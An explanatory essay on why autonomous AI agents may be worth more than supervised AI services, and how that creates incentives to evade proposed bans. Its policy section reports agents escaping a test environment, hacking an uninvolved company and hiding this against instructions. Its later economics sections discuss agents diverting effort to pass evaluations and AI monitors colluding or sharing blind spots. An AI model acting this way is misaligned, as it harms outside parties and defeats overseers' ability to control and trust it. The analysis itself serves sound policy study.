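# The economic value of autonomous AI agents and the incentive to evade a ban on them

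## Bounded services, autonomous agents and what a ban would forbid

A proposed ban on autonomous AI agents would forbid AI systems that pursue broad goals on their own, but would let people use AI for tasks they specify and supervise. Supporters hope to keep most of AI's usefulness while avoiding the danger of very capable systems that act outside human control. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have introduced bills that come close to such a ban.

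A rule of this kind gives people a reason to cheat, because a company that secretly runs an agent may earn more than competitors that use only supervised AI. The more it earns, the harder the rule is to enforce.

### One job done two ways

A bounded service is an AI system that does a specified task with limited time and resources, while a person directs or approves its consequential actions. An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a broad goal over a long period, and chooses and carries out its own actions without a person approving each step.

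A company that makes garden furniture has to buy timber, screws, packaging and freight. With bounded services, its purchasing manager asks one system to forecast how many screws the factory will need by spring, and another to find suppliers and compare their prices. A third drafts the email asking for a discount. Each system stops when it has delivered its result. The manager reads the comparison, picks a supplier and signs the order. If a timber shipment falls through on Saturday night, an alert sits in the manager's inbox until Monday.

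With an autonomous agent, the company opens an account with a spending limit and gives the agent one standing instruction, to keep the factory supplied as cheaply as possible. The agent runs for years and sends the manager a monthly report. It finds suppliers, negotiates, signs contracts and pays invoices, and on Saturday night it replaces the lost shipment within minutes. It may also do things nobody thought to ask for, such as renting a warehouse because timber looks cheap this month.

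The same AI model could be used in both cases. The cases differ in how broad the goal is, how long the system runs and who authorises its actions. The agent is worth more to the company when the manager's approval takes more time and money.

### Drexler's comprehensive services

The best-known case that bounded services would be enough is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started from what AI developers do and what their products are for. Earlier writers on advanced AI had mostly pictured a single mind-like agent with goals of its own.

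*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop slides, presents its argument as questions and answers. AI systems come from research and development, and they provide services by performing tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can automate those too, and AI technology then improves faster and faster. The end point is a collection of services that can do anything a general intelligence could do, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

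The collection can take on new tasks because it includes a service that develops new services, so no single system in it has to be general. If the furniture company wants to check its timber for illegal logging and no existing product does that, a development service builds one. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes a CAIS service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Each service may be far better than any human at its own task.

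Drexler treats agents as one class of product among many and denies that progress depends on them. He argues that a unified, general agent offers no compelling value over services, because the two designs organise similar functions in different ways and people want the functions. He also argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. He says human oversight need not slow AI research, since people can guide and monitor the work from outside its fastest loop, and he counts oversight as a source of value in design and planning.

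If all of that is right, a ban on agents would cost almost nothing, and hardly anyone would break it for money. Drexler made this strong claim in January 2019, before large language models had become commercial products. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after months of conversations with Drexler, called the ideas important but was sceptical about many of the conclusions. The claim also leaves out a motive for cheating. Even if services might do all the same productive work as an agent, an individual who wants more money could still put a high value on a system that earns it unsupervised.

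### Why a services world might need a ban

A services world is an economy in which people use bounded services widely and the law forbids autonomous agents. Drexler's slides call his model "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". So far as it is a forecast, it needs no enforcement, because people build services when they want them. The law would have to be enforced against people who want autonomous agents instead.

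Drexler acknowledges that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build and could empower bad actors, and he lists both among the risks of his model. As services improve, strongly self-modifying agents become easier to obtain even though they are less useful. Someone with an excellent AI-development service can order an agent from it, as the furniture company ordered its timber checker, and other people may suffer the damage.

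Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a small existing example, a safety exercise in which more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company that had no part in the exercise. The agents were looking for answers to an assignment. They tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that it went against their supervisors' instructions. The theft of answers was nowhere near a catastrophe, but it shows that one firm's agents can injure another firm that never agreed to the risk. The MP who tabled the British bill made a larger-scale version of this argument in PoliticsHome, saying that nobody would control a superintelligent system built with anything like current methods, so it would threaten every country, including the one that made it.

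Whether this justifies a ban depends partly on how well everyone else can defend themselves. Drexler expected that any dangerous agents would appear in a world that already had superintelligent-level services, and he thought those services could mitigate a range of the risks. The case for a ban is stronger if attack is easier than defence, or if agents arrive before the defensive services do, which looks close to the situation in 2026.

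### The bills

The most developed American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Its several parts differ in what they would forbid.

The permanent ban covers superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines this as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that people could easily modify to do so.

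A temporary pause would cover advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. According to Stan, it would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules in place. Any company building or selling such systems would then need a charter. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI.

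The bill's furthest-reaching part is a list of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it describes as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, gives the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another as the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits. Deployment includes internal use, so a company could not escape the ban by keeping the system in-house.

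Autonomy is not one of these five traits. They describe what a system can do, whereas the difference between a service and an agent is in how people use it. A model that can automate AI research would be banned even if a scientist approved its every step, while a purchasing agent that ran unsupervised for years would be legal if its underlying model was weak enough. In practice the two distinctions probably overlap a good deal, since the models that make the best agents tend to have the listed traits. A 2025 Senate bill on evaluating AI comes closer to the idea of an autonomous agent. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) reports that the bill describes superintelligence partly by its ability to operate autonomously for long periods. The bill would require evaluation rather than impose a ban.

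In Britain, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligent systems. It would also monitor and restrict precursors, according to the *UK ASI Draft Bill* from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on extinction risk from AI. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it as a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. The American bill is also unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

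A narrower measure may have a better chance of passing. In November 2026 Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought it might win some Republican support. Such a bill would not ban the furniture company's purchasing agent.

Agents are already in wide commercial use, most visibly in writing software. The sponsors' press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, and Reason argues that on this description the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories have already built. Reason is hostile to the bill, but its inference looks right. This matters for evasion because a ban on agents in 2026 would take a working product away from customers who know what it earns them and have organised their work around it, whereas a ban on a future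 technology would deny people only something they have never had.

### Three quantities

A large forecast of what AI will add to the economy does not imply an equally large incentive to break a ban, because that inference treats three different amounts as one.

The total value of AI is everything AI adds compared with having no AI. The value gap is the value autonomous agents would produce minus the value the best legal bounded services would produce. The evader's gain is the part of the value gap that one person, firm or state breaking the ban could keep, after subtracting the costs of hiding.

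The total value of AI, the value gap and the evader's gain can differ greatly. Suppose the furniture company spends $50 million a year on supplies. The best legal services would save it $4 million, and an autonomous agent would save it $5 million. The total value of AI to the company, if it could use agents, is $5 million, and the value gap is $1 million. If the company ran an agent illegally, the illicit supplier would charge $250,000 more than a legal provider, and concealment would cost another $150,000, including payment to a manager who pretends to have read the orders. The evader's gain would then be $600,000. Using the total value of AI to measure the incentive to evade the ban would overstate it more than eightfold.

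Evasion pays when the evader's gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the punishment.

The value gap can be measured for the whole economy or for the people who own and run the agents. These measures differ when an agent makes money by taking it from somebody else. For example, an agent that outbids a rival for the last cheap timber enriches its owner without producing any timber. The owner's gain is what matters for the incentive to evade a ban.

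### Where the line falls

A bounded service can become an autonomous agent gradually. In the purchasing example, the manager might approve each order, a day's orders in one batch, only orders above $10,000, or only the annual budget. By the end of that sequence the service has become an autonomous agent, but it is hard to name the step at which it happened. Approval can also stop being a real check without any change in the formal arrangement, as when a manager clicks through four hundred orders in an hour. And services can combine into something their users did not intend. If the forecast triggers the supplier search and the search triggers the order, the chain may behave much like an agent even though each link is bounded. Drexler wrote that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour call for further study.

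Every estimate of the value gap depends on where the law draws the line, because that determines what the best *legal* service may do. Suppose the law lets services place routine orders below $10,000 without approval, and this raises the furniture company's legal savings from $4 million to $4.7 million. The value gap falls to $300,000. Breaking the ban still costs $400,000 in concealment and illicit supply, so the company would lose money by cheating even if it were never caught. Suppose instead that the law requires a person to approve every message to a supplier, and legal savings drop to $2 million. The value gap is then $3 million and the evader's gain $2.6 million, although the technology is the same. A stricter ban covers more of the systems that might be dangerous, but it also makes evasion more profitable.

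## Why agents can be worth more than supervised services

The main reason to think agents are worth more than bounded services is that they avoid the time and expense of getting approval. How much more they are worth depends on how long people take to check the work and what problems they find.

### The limit set by a human step

The best-known version of the argument is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. The essay compares agents with "tools", AI systems that only supply information or advice and leave people to approve and carry out every action.

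His economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less, because the parts that stay slow come to take up most of the time. Suppose human review took a share h of a job's original time, and AI now does everything else s times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

The speed-up cannot exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. If review took 50% of the original time, the job can run at most twice as fast, and if review took 10%, at most ten times as fast.

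For example, a purchase might once have taken the furniture company ten hours, including one hour for the manager's review. If AI does the other nine hours of work a hundred times faster, that work takes about five minutes and the whole purchase takes about 65. Before AI, skipping the review would have cut the time only from ten hours to nine, which was hardly worth the risk, but now it would cut the time from 65 minutes to five. The table shows the general pattern.

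| Speed of the AI's part | Speed-up with review, h = 50% | Further gain from dropping review | Speed-up with review, h = 10% | Further gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 1× | 2× | 1× | 1.1× |
| 10 times faster | 1.8× | 11× | 5.3× | 2.1× |
| 100 times faster | 2.0× | 101× | 9.2× | 12× |
| No limit | 2× | No limit | 10× | No limit |

As AI improves, firms are more tempted to drop the human reviewer, even if the reviewer works as well as before. Gwern adds that a firm might eventually prefer an AI that is worse in many respects, if it is fast or cheap enough without a person.

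The formula describes elapsed time, though, which is not always worth money. A company that orders its winter timber in July loses nothing if approval takes a day. It can also handle more orders by hiring ten managers to review ten at once, although each order still takes just as long.

Drexler accepts the speed argument for what he calls tactical tasks, such as missile guidance and high-frequency trading. For strategic decisions, he thinks quality matters more than speed, and an AI that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. Even a person in a hurry can choose among those quickly. People can also approve conditional plans in advance. For example, the purchasing manager could avoid most of the trouble with Saturday night's timber by authorising a service on Friday to replace any lost shipment from a listed supplier, at up to 10% above the usual price.

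Some delays from human checks are harder to avoid by planning ahead. For example, Drexler would have people split a project to cure cancer into narrower goals that they can check. The blogger Peter McCluskey, quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?*, guessed that these checks might delay a cure by hours or by months compared with an agent. He could not think of a realistic case in which delay would create a strong incentive to use an agent, but found this one "close enough to be unsettling". The strength of the incentive here depends mostly on whether the delay is hours or months, which nobody has measured.

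Drexler points out that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loop. This suggests another way to save time, because only a person acting inside the process adds to h. But he is writing about basic research, which need not affect the outside world directly, and he says applications raise different concerns. A purchasing system that signs contracts while a person merely monitors it is an autonomous agent, so a ban would rule out saving time this way.

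### When the reviewer makes the result worse

Chess shows how a useful supervisor can become a liability. Gwern recounts the history of "advanced chess", in which human-computer teams compete against each other. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to catch blunders. Over the next few years, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to the software but still won games by choosing well among the moves it suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, because the opposing program could exploit even a misclick. People now mostly prepare openings for the programs to play.

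Supervised services were therefore the best arrangement in chess for only about a decade. This is evidence against the idea that a human check always adds something, but it is weaker evidence about purchasing, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning a chess game. The furniture company's manager may know that the owner plans to drop the teak range next year, in which case buying teak would be a mistake, however well the system did it. Chess suggests that people will lose their advantage in choosing how to get what they want well before they lose it in saying what they want.

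Review can also become less effective while the reviewer stays in place. Gwern compares people who supervise good software to drivers who follow satellite navigation and lose the ability to notice its errors. He also describes the US Air Force's difficulty in finding enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that operational pressure was leading those pilots to rubber-stamp decisions. Review of this kind adds delay and almost no safety, so someone evading the ban loses very little by removing it.

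Users of coding agents already make this choice. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let it work with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, presumably because experienced users find that approving each step takes more effort than it saves. Anthropic also reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Both figures show demand for agents, but they don't measure how much of the agents' value would remain if the law required approvals, since many people steer coding agents as they work.

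### Can an agent always do what a tool does?

Gwern offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to act as a tool by only giving advice, so it can match the tool and do better when acting helps. He adds that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and looks far enough ahead to benefit from its exploration.

Those conditions matter a great deal because an extra option can leave the owner worse off if the agent chooses badly. Suppose an agent would save the furniture company $1 million a year more than the best legal services, but has a 2% chance each year of committing the company to a contract that loses $30 million. The expected loss is $600,000 a year, which leaves an advantage of $400,000. If the chance is 4%, the expected loss is $1.2 million, and the company does better with the services.

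The proof also omits liability and the loss of control. An insurer may refuse to cover contracts that nobody approved. After three years of automated purchasing, the company may have no employee who knows its suppliers, which would make the agent hard to replace even if it got worse. Gwern grants that regulation and fear of rare disasters or of many systems failing together could slow or stop the adoption of agents. He is probably right that the pressure to adopt them will remain, but it can be much weaker than the proof suggests.

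His second argument is that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. A system that can act can choose what to learn from. It can ask for the examples it is least sure about, or run an experiment and stop as soon as the answer is clear. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

Much of this evidence has little bearing on a ban. Gwern's "actions" include selecting which parts of an input a neural network focuses on and automatically searching for better training settings, and bounded services can do both. AlphaGo played itself on simulated boards, so a developer could use the same method to train a service the ban allows. A ban would prevent agents from learning by acting in the outside world without supervision, as when a purchasing agent places small orders with twenty unknown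 sawmills to find out which ones deliver.

Tools and agents may also be specialised forms of the same underlying model. Language models get much of their ability from learning to predict a huge, fixed body of text, and developers then train them further as chatbots or agents. If most of the ability comes from that first stage, legal services can be nearly as capable as illegal agents, and the agents are worth more mainly because they are faster and need less human attention. This argument was easier to make in 2022 than it is now, because developers have since come to rely much more on training in which models learn from their own attempts. But that training also takes place before anyone decides whether to use the model with supervision.

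### Cheap work and expensive checking

Amdahl's law treats the time for review as given. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, try to explain why it stays high while the rest of the work gets cheaper. They give each task two costs. In simplified notation, the cost of automating it is

c_A = H / (K × (A + P))

where H represents how complex the task is to measure, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is private data. The cost of verifying the result is

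c_H = w × t / S

where t is the time before the truth about the result comes out, S is the checker's experience and w is the checker's wage, which rises with experience.

Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automation but does not change the cost of verification. The delay t before a problem shows up may be milliseconds for a program that fails to compile, or years for an investment in a start-up. The purchasing manager can see in seconds that a new supplier is cheaper, but may need two winters to learn whether its timber warps. More experienced checkers spot problems sooner, but they reduce the cost of verification only if their pay rises more slowly than their speed.

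Catalini and colleagues call the region where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone". Users would lose the most from a ban on agents in this region. A legal service must include verification, which may cost more than the task is worth, while an illegal agent does the work without it. A firm that skips verification keeps the gain, while other people bear some of the risk. Catalini and colleagues give a small existing example, "secret cyborgs", who are employees who use AI illicitly at work and hide it from their managers. They also expect good checkers to become scarcer, because people learn to check by doing junior work, which AI is taking over.

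This argument is theoretical, because Catalini, Hui and Wu chose their equations to express it and did not estimate them from data. Their model therefore predicts the direction of the value gap but not its size. The model does fit how AI has been adopted so far. The first successful products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a user can judge almost at once, and agents have spread furthest in software, where automated tests catch many errors quickly. But supervised services lose little in work that is easy to check, so the popularity of coding agents may be weak evidence of how much agents would be worth in work that is hard to check.

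### One check at the end

Review need not follow every step. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a sequence of steps that a worker can do by hand or give to AI. The worker must check an AI step that stands alone. But AI can also run several steps in a row, with one check of the final output, and repeat the whole run until it passes. If the check takes time t and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected human time is

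t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

One of their examples has three steps. The units are arbitrary, so call them minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is considered separately, the worker should do the first two by hand and leave only the third to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI runs all three and the worker checks only the final result, the total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The AI gets the whole sequence right only about one time in four, but this hardly matters because each failure takes four minutes to check and the worker no longer spends 25 minutes on the first step.

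A bounded service can have this saving too, since a person still approves the result. In the model, AI can retry without harm, as when a worker throws away a bad draft. But the furniture company cannot throw away a signed contract, so a law that requires approval of consequential actions will interrupt some chains. The loss depends heavily on where the checks fall, so two laws could require equally many checks and leave very different value gaps. With the same numbers, a compulsory check after the second step raises the total only from 15.6 to 16.7 minutes, while one after the first step raises it to 35.4 minutes and wipes out the saving.

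A fully autonomous agent would also skip the final check. In this example that would be absurd, because three in four results would be wrong. If every step succeeded 99% of the time, the agent would be right 97% of the time, and the final check would take about 4.1 minutes. Skipping it would then be worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong result was worth less than about 139 minutes of the worker's time. That might be true of an order for printer paper, but not of an order for a year's supply of timber.

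To look for chaining in practice, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of which tasks AI could do with data on which tasks people give to Anthropic's models. They took the order of the tasks partly from documented business processes and partly from a language model. Steps done by AI were next to one another far more often than expected by chance. AI did a smaller share of the work in jobs where the steps suited to it were scattered, even when the number of suitable steps was comparable. This supports the idea that interruptions are costly, though it does not measure the cost. Their economic model also implies that gains come in jumps, because a firm may ignore small improvements in AI until a longer chain becomes worthwhile and then reorganise all at once. An estimate of the value gap could therefore go out of date quickly.

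The two models differ on whether longer work is harder to check, which affects how much value a ban would forgo. Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a long chain takes no more time than checking its last step. Catalini and colleagues assume that checking costs more when the truth takes longer to emerge, as it usually does in long and ambitious projects. If a final check costs the same however long the work is, services that end in one human approval can capture most of the value agents offer. If the cost rises, agents have the largest advantage in the broad, long-running work that a ban would forbid. The first assumption probably holds for work such as code with good tests, and the second for work such as choosing suppliers.

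### Deals that nobody would have made

Agents may also do business that was never worth a person's time. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, argues that the main economic promise of agents is lower transaction costs, meaning the costs of finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and making sure the other side keeps them. An agent can ask for many quotes at once, keep trying after repeated failures and watch a market for months. Before, a buyer or broker would have arranged some of these deals, but others would not have happened.

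Rothschild, in *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, a comment on that chapter, points to small, frequent transactions that are infeasible with a person in the loop, such as purchases of digital content for less than a cent. A manager paid $60 an hour costs about 1.7 cents a second, so even a one-second approval would cost more than the purchase. If the law requires approval of each transaction, all the value of these transactions is part of the value gap, but if approval of a monthly budget is enough, most of that value can be obtained legally.

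In larger deals, services can still provide part of the benefit by searching and comparing options before a person decides. Rothschild notes that letting an agent complete the transaction adds complexity and makes a mistake about what the buyer wants more consequential. Shahidi and colleagues expect such mistakes to depend on the kind of choice. A person selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, whereas a buyer may care about dozens of things and be unable to state them all. Agents should therefore improve on advice more for people selling houses than for people buying them.

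Shahidi and colleagues also warn that widespread use of agents could cause congestion and lead sellers to obscure their prices. If every furniture maker's agent asked every sawmill for a quote each hour, the sawmills would probably stop answering. These effects would reduce what agents add to the whole economy, but they would not reduce a lone evader's gain in the same way, since almost nobody else would have an agent.

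### Could combined services do as well?

Drexler's reply to most of this is that users can combine services. A full set would include one that coordinates the others and gives the user a single seamless interface, so together they could do what people expect of a general agent.

In *Comments on CAIS*, the sceptical response to Drexler mentioned earlier, Richard Ngo doubts that separate services would fit together so well, because many complex tasks do not divide neatly. While writing the essay, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revise it, and he could not see how separate services would share that work. He expects systems that learn their own internal structure to outcompete systems whose parts people can understand. He also expects efficiency to push people out, since a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve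 on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it.

Hanson thinks critics like Ngo overrate the advantages of large unified systems. He compares these critics to the followers of Marx who expected capitalism to end in a few giant firms. Economists have studied at length when a firm should make something itself rather than buy it. Making it tends to be better when the work needs tight coordination with the firm's central decisions, or when a useful contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise smaller units tend to be more efficient, and Hanson sees no reason to assume AI will be an exception.

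Ngo was largely right that one general model would take over many jobs that separate systems might have done, as large language models now do. This weakens the case for services less than it seems to, because a general model can still do bounded tasks for a person who approves the results. Hanson's opposing argument has a similar gap because it is about the size of systems, and many small services that trade with one another without human approval would be just as illegal as one big agent. Human approval is the main cost of supervised services, and Ngo's example of a chief executive supports this point better than any argument about how modular AI will be.

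Companies have faced the same trade-off without AI. A founder with a few hundred employees can still settle most details personally, but that leaves time for little else. With several thousand, the founder has to give managers broad aims and let them work out the rest. An investor with stakes in fifty companies looks mainly at their profits. People delegate more broadly because supervision takes up their attention, even when they know that managers sometimes pursue their own aims. But owners also keep budgets, audits and the power to dismiss people, so the comparison supports broader delegation more than unlimited delegation.

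### What narrows the gap

Better checking makes the supervised services that a ban permits more valuable, without legalising agents. Drexler proposes using AI systems to criticise other AI systems' plans, monitor their actions and warn people of problems. If this lets the purchasing manager concentrate on the few doubtful orders, and cuts review from 10% of the original time to 1%, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Catalini and colleagues note that once a check becomes measurable, as with an automated software test, machines can do it too, so its cost falls along with the cost of the work being checked.

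They also warn that AI checking AI can create false confidence, because both systems may have the same blind spots. Drexler proposes using diverse systems, and argues that collusion among them is fragile and easy to disrupt. That addresses collusion well, but two models that learned from similar data can miss the same error without colluding. Machine checking will probably narrow the gap most where an independent fact settles the matter, such as whether the timber arrived, and less where the checker has only its own judgement to go on.

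The failures of agents narrow the gap from the other side. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a firm that gives an agent computing capacity A, knowing that the agent may divert an amount b to something the owner does not value, such as passing an evaluation without solving the problem behind it. The agent chooses b to maximise

m × Π(A − b) + f(b)

where Π is the firm's profit, f is the agent's reward from the diversion and m is the expected share of profit left after a possible economy-wide loss. The owner earns a profit only on A − b, so a forecast that treats all of an agent's capacity as useful work overstates the value gap.

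Diversion across the economy also makes the common loss more likely. This lowers the return on honest work relative to the agent's private reward, which encourages more diversion. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Prices have the opposite effect. When agents do less useful work, firms want fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence because AI systems were answering a question about whether AI systems behave well. His example of harm to other firms is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, one of the cases of misbehaviour that AI laboratories disclosed in 2026.

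Harm to other firms lowers the value of agents to society, but it lowers an evader's gain only if somebody traces the harm to the evader and makes it pay. The evader does bear its own losses, because a company that runs an agent illegally cannot easily insure against the agent's mistakes or sue the supplier when it fails. The same unreliable agent is therefore worth less to it than to a legal user.

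## What agents could earn by doing people's work

The largest market for autonomous agents would be the work that people now do for pay. Forecasts of what AI could add there range from almost nothing to economic growth of 30% a year. Nearly all of them estimate the total value of AI, but the incentive to break a ban depends on the value gap, which is the value agents would add beyond what supervised services could provide. A forecast therefore helps only if it shows the size of that gap.

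### How economists build a labour forecast

The usual method starts from wages:

annual saving = wage bill × share of tasks AI can do × share of those tasks on which firms use AI × cost saving per task

Suppose the furniture company pays its office staff $10 million a year, and half of that pay goes to tasks AI can do. If the company uses AI for 40% of those tasks, and each one then costs 30% less, it saves $600,000 a year.

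If that figure is for bounded services, finding the value gap requires a second calculation for agents. Agents run on the same models, so they may be able to do about the same share of tasks. But without the cost of approval, they might save 50% on each task instead of 30%, and the company might find them worth using on 60% of the tasks instead of 40%. The saving would then be $1.5 million, and the value gap $900,000. Together, these two modest changes would make agents worth two and a half times as much as services. Most published forecasts are based on one calculation that uses the same saving for every kind of AI.

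For a national forecast, economists use labour's share of income in place of the wage bill, which gives the gain as a fraction of output. *AI Economics* (2026) writes the formula, a use of what economists call Hulten's theorem, as

productivity gain ≈ task scope × feasibility × labour share × gain per task

Task scope is the share of tasks AI can do, weighted by wages, and feasibility is the share of those tasks for which AI is worth its cost. Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how efficiently an economy turns inputs into output. The formula is an approximation for small changes, so it is more reliable for a forecast of a 1% change than for one in which AI takes over most jobs.

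### Forecasts built from today's tasks

The best-known low forecast is Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist at MIT, estimated that AI could affect 20% of American tasks, that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, and that they would save 27% of the labour cost on each. These inputs appear in a collection of fourteen forecasts by the economist Tom Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. With a labour share of about 57%, the result is

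0.20 × 0.23 × 0.57 × 0.27 ≈ 0.71%

That is the total gain over ten years. In an economy that produces about $30 trillion a year, it comes to roughly $210 billion a year by the end of the decade. Acemoglu later lowered his estimate of the gain to 0.66%, and he thought even this might be too high because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

Acemoglu's model covers both automation and assistance, but he applies the same saving to both, taken from studies of people working with AI assistants. His result is therefore closer to a forecast for the services world than to one for agents. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* follows the same approach and also combines the gains from making workers more efficient with those from replacing them. It puts the total gain at 1.5% by 2035, partly because its forecasters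 expect the saving per task to grow from about 25% to 40% over the coming decades.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects more. In 2024 its economists forecast that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. They assumed a 30% saving per task and traced the effects from one industry to another. Cheaper legal work helps the furniture company, for example, but industries that AI barely improves become a larger share of the economy and hold down average productivity growth. This forecast accounts better for how gains spread, but it still assumes the same saving for all AI.

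Goldman Sachs's 2023 report forecast that widespread adoption of AI would add 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth for ten years. It also estimated that AI would replace 7% of American employment, assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected. The bank's economists treated a job as replaceable when AI could do at least half of its tasks, regardless of who authorised the AI's actions, which is what a ban would depend on. The furniture company's purchasing manager might well fall in the 7%, since AI can forecast, compare suppliers and draft emails, even if the law still required a person to approve every order.

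McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* gives a much larger figure. It estimates that agents and robots could generate about $2.9 trillion a year in the United States by 2030, in a scenario midway between slow and fast adoption. Existing technology could in theory automate 57% of American working hours, with agents accounting for 44 percentage points and robots for 13. The title can mislead, because McKinsey uses "agents" for all machines that automate non-physical work, including some that don't use AI. A program that only reads invoices would count. McKinsey also expects people to guide, supervise and verify even highly automatable work. The $2.9 trillion is therefore the total value of automation in an economy rather like the services world with robots added, and could be many times what someone would gain by breaking a ban on agents.

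### Forecasts of full automation

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh ranked tasks by how much computing they require and assumed that AI can do every task below a threshold that rises exponentially. According to Cunningham, if AI can do every task within 20 years, growth reaches about 18% a year, and wages fall by about 85% because machines have made labour plentiful.

Korinek and Suh also modelled a business-as-usual scenario, in which tasks have no maximum complexity and some always remain for people. The difference between their two scenarios comes from what AI is able to do, which a ban on agents would not change, so it does not measure how much more agents are worth than bounded services. Bounded services could do even the hardest task in the model, as long as a person approved the result.

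With its default settings, the GATE model from Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, projects economic growth of 30% a year by 2035. In the model, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. It also implies that the world should have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, which is most of a year's American output. That implausible figure is a good reason not to take the model's numbers literally. Its developers offer it for qualitative insight, and Ege Erdil, the lead author, said he did not expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

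Both models treat automation as AI replacing people, so they describe something like a world of agents. Because neither includes a second economy in which equally capable AI must get approval to act, they can't be used to calculate how much value autonomy adds.

In Cunningham's collection, most economists expect AI to add 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, while most AI insiders expect 3 to 30. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15% a year, and that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that it could reach 30% or more.

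### Why the forecasts differ

Some of the disagreement is about how much work AI will affect. In 2023, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek did a calculation very similar to Acemoglu's. They assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that cognitive work is 60% of the economy, which gives a gain of 18%, about 25 times Acemoglu's. The gain per task is similar in the two forecasts, and nearly all the difference comes from applying it to 60% of the economy instead of 4.6% of tasks.

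AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces the choice of such inputs partly to a dispute about hard tasks. Acemoglu calls a task easy if success can be measured objectively and the steps to it are simple, as in transcribing audio. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person, depend on context, and the result may not be clear for a long time. He expects AI to contribute little to hard tasks within ten years. Korinek thinks difficulty is a matter of degree, so he expects AI to do harder tasks as developers use more computing power.

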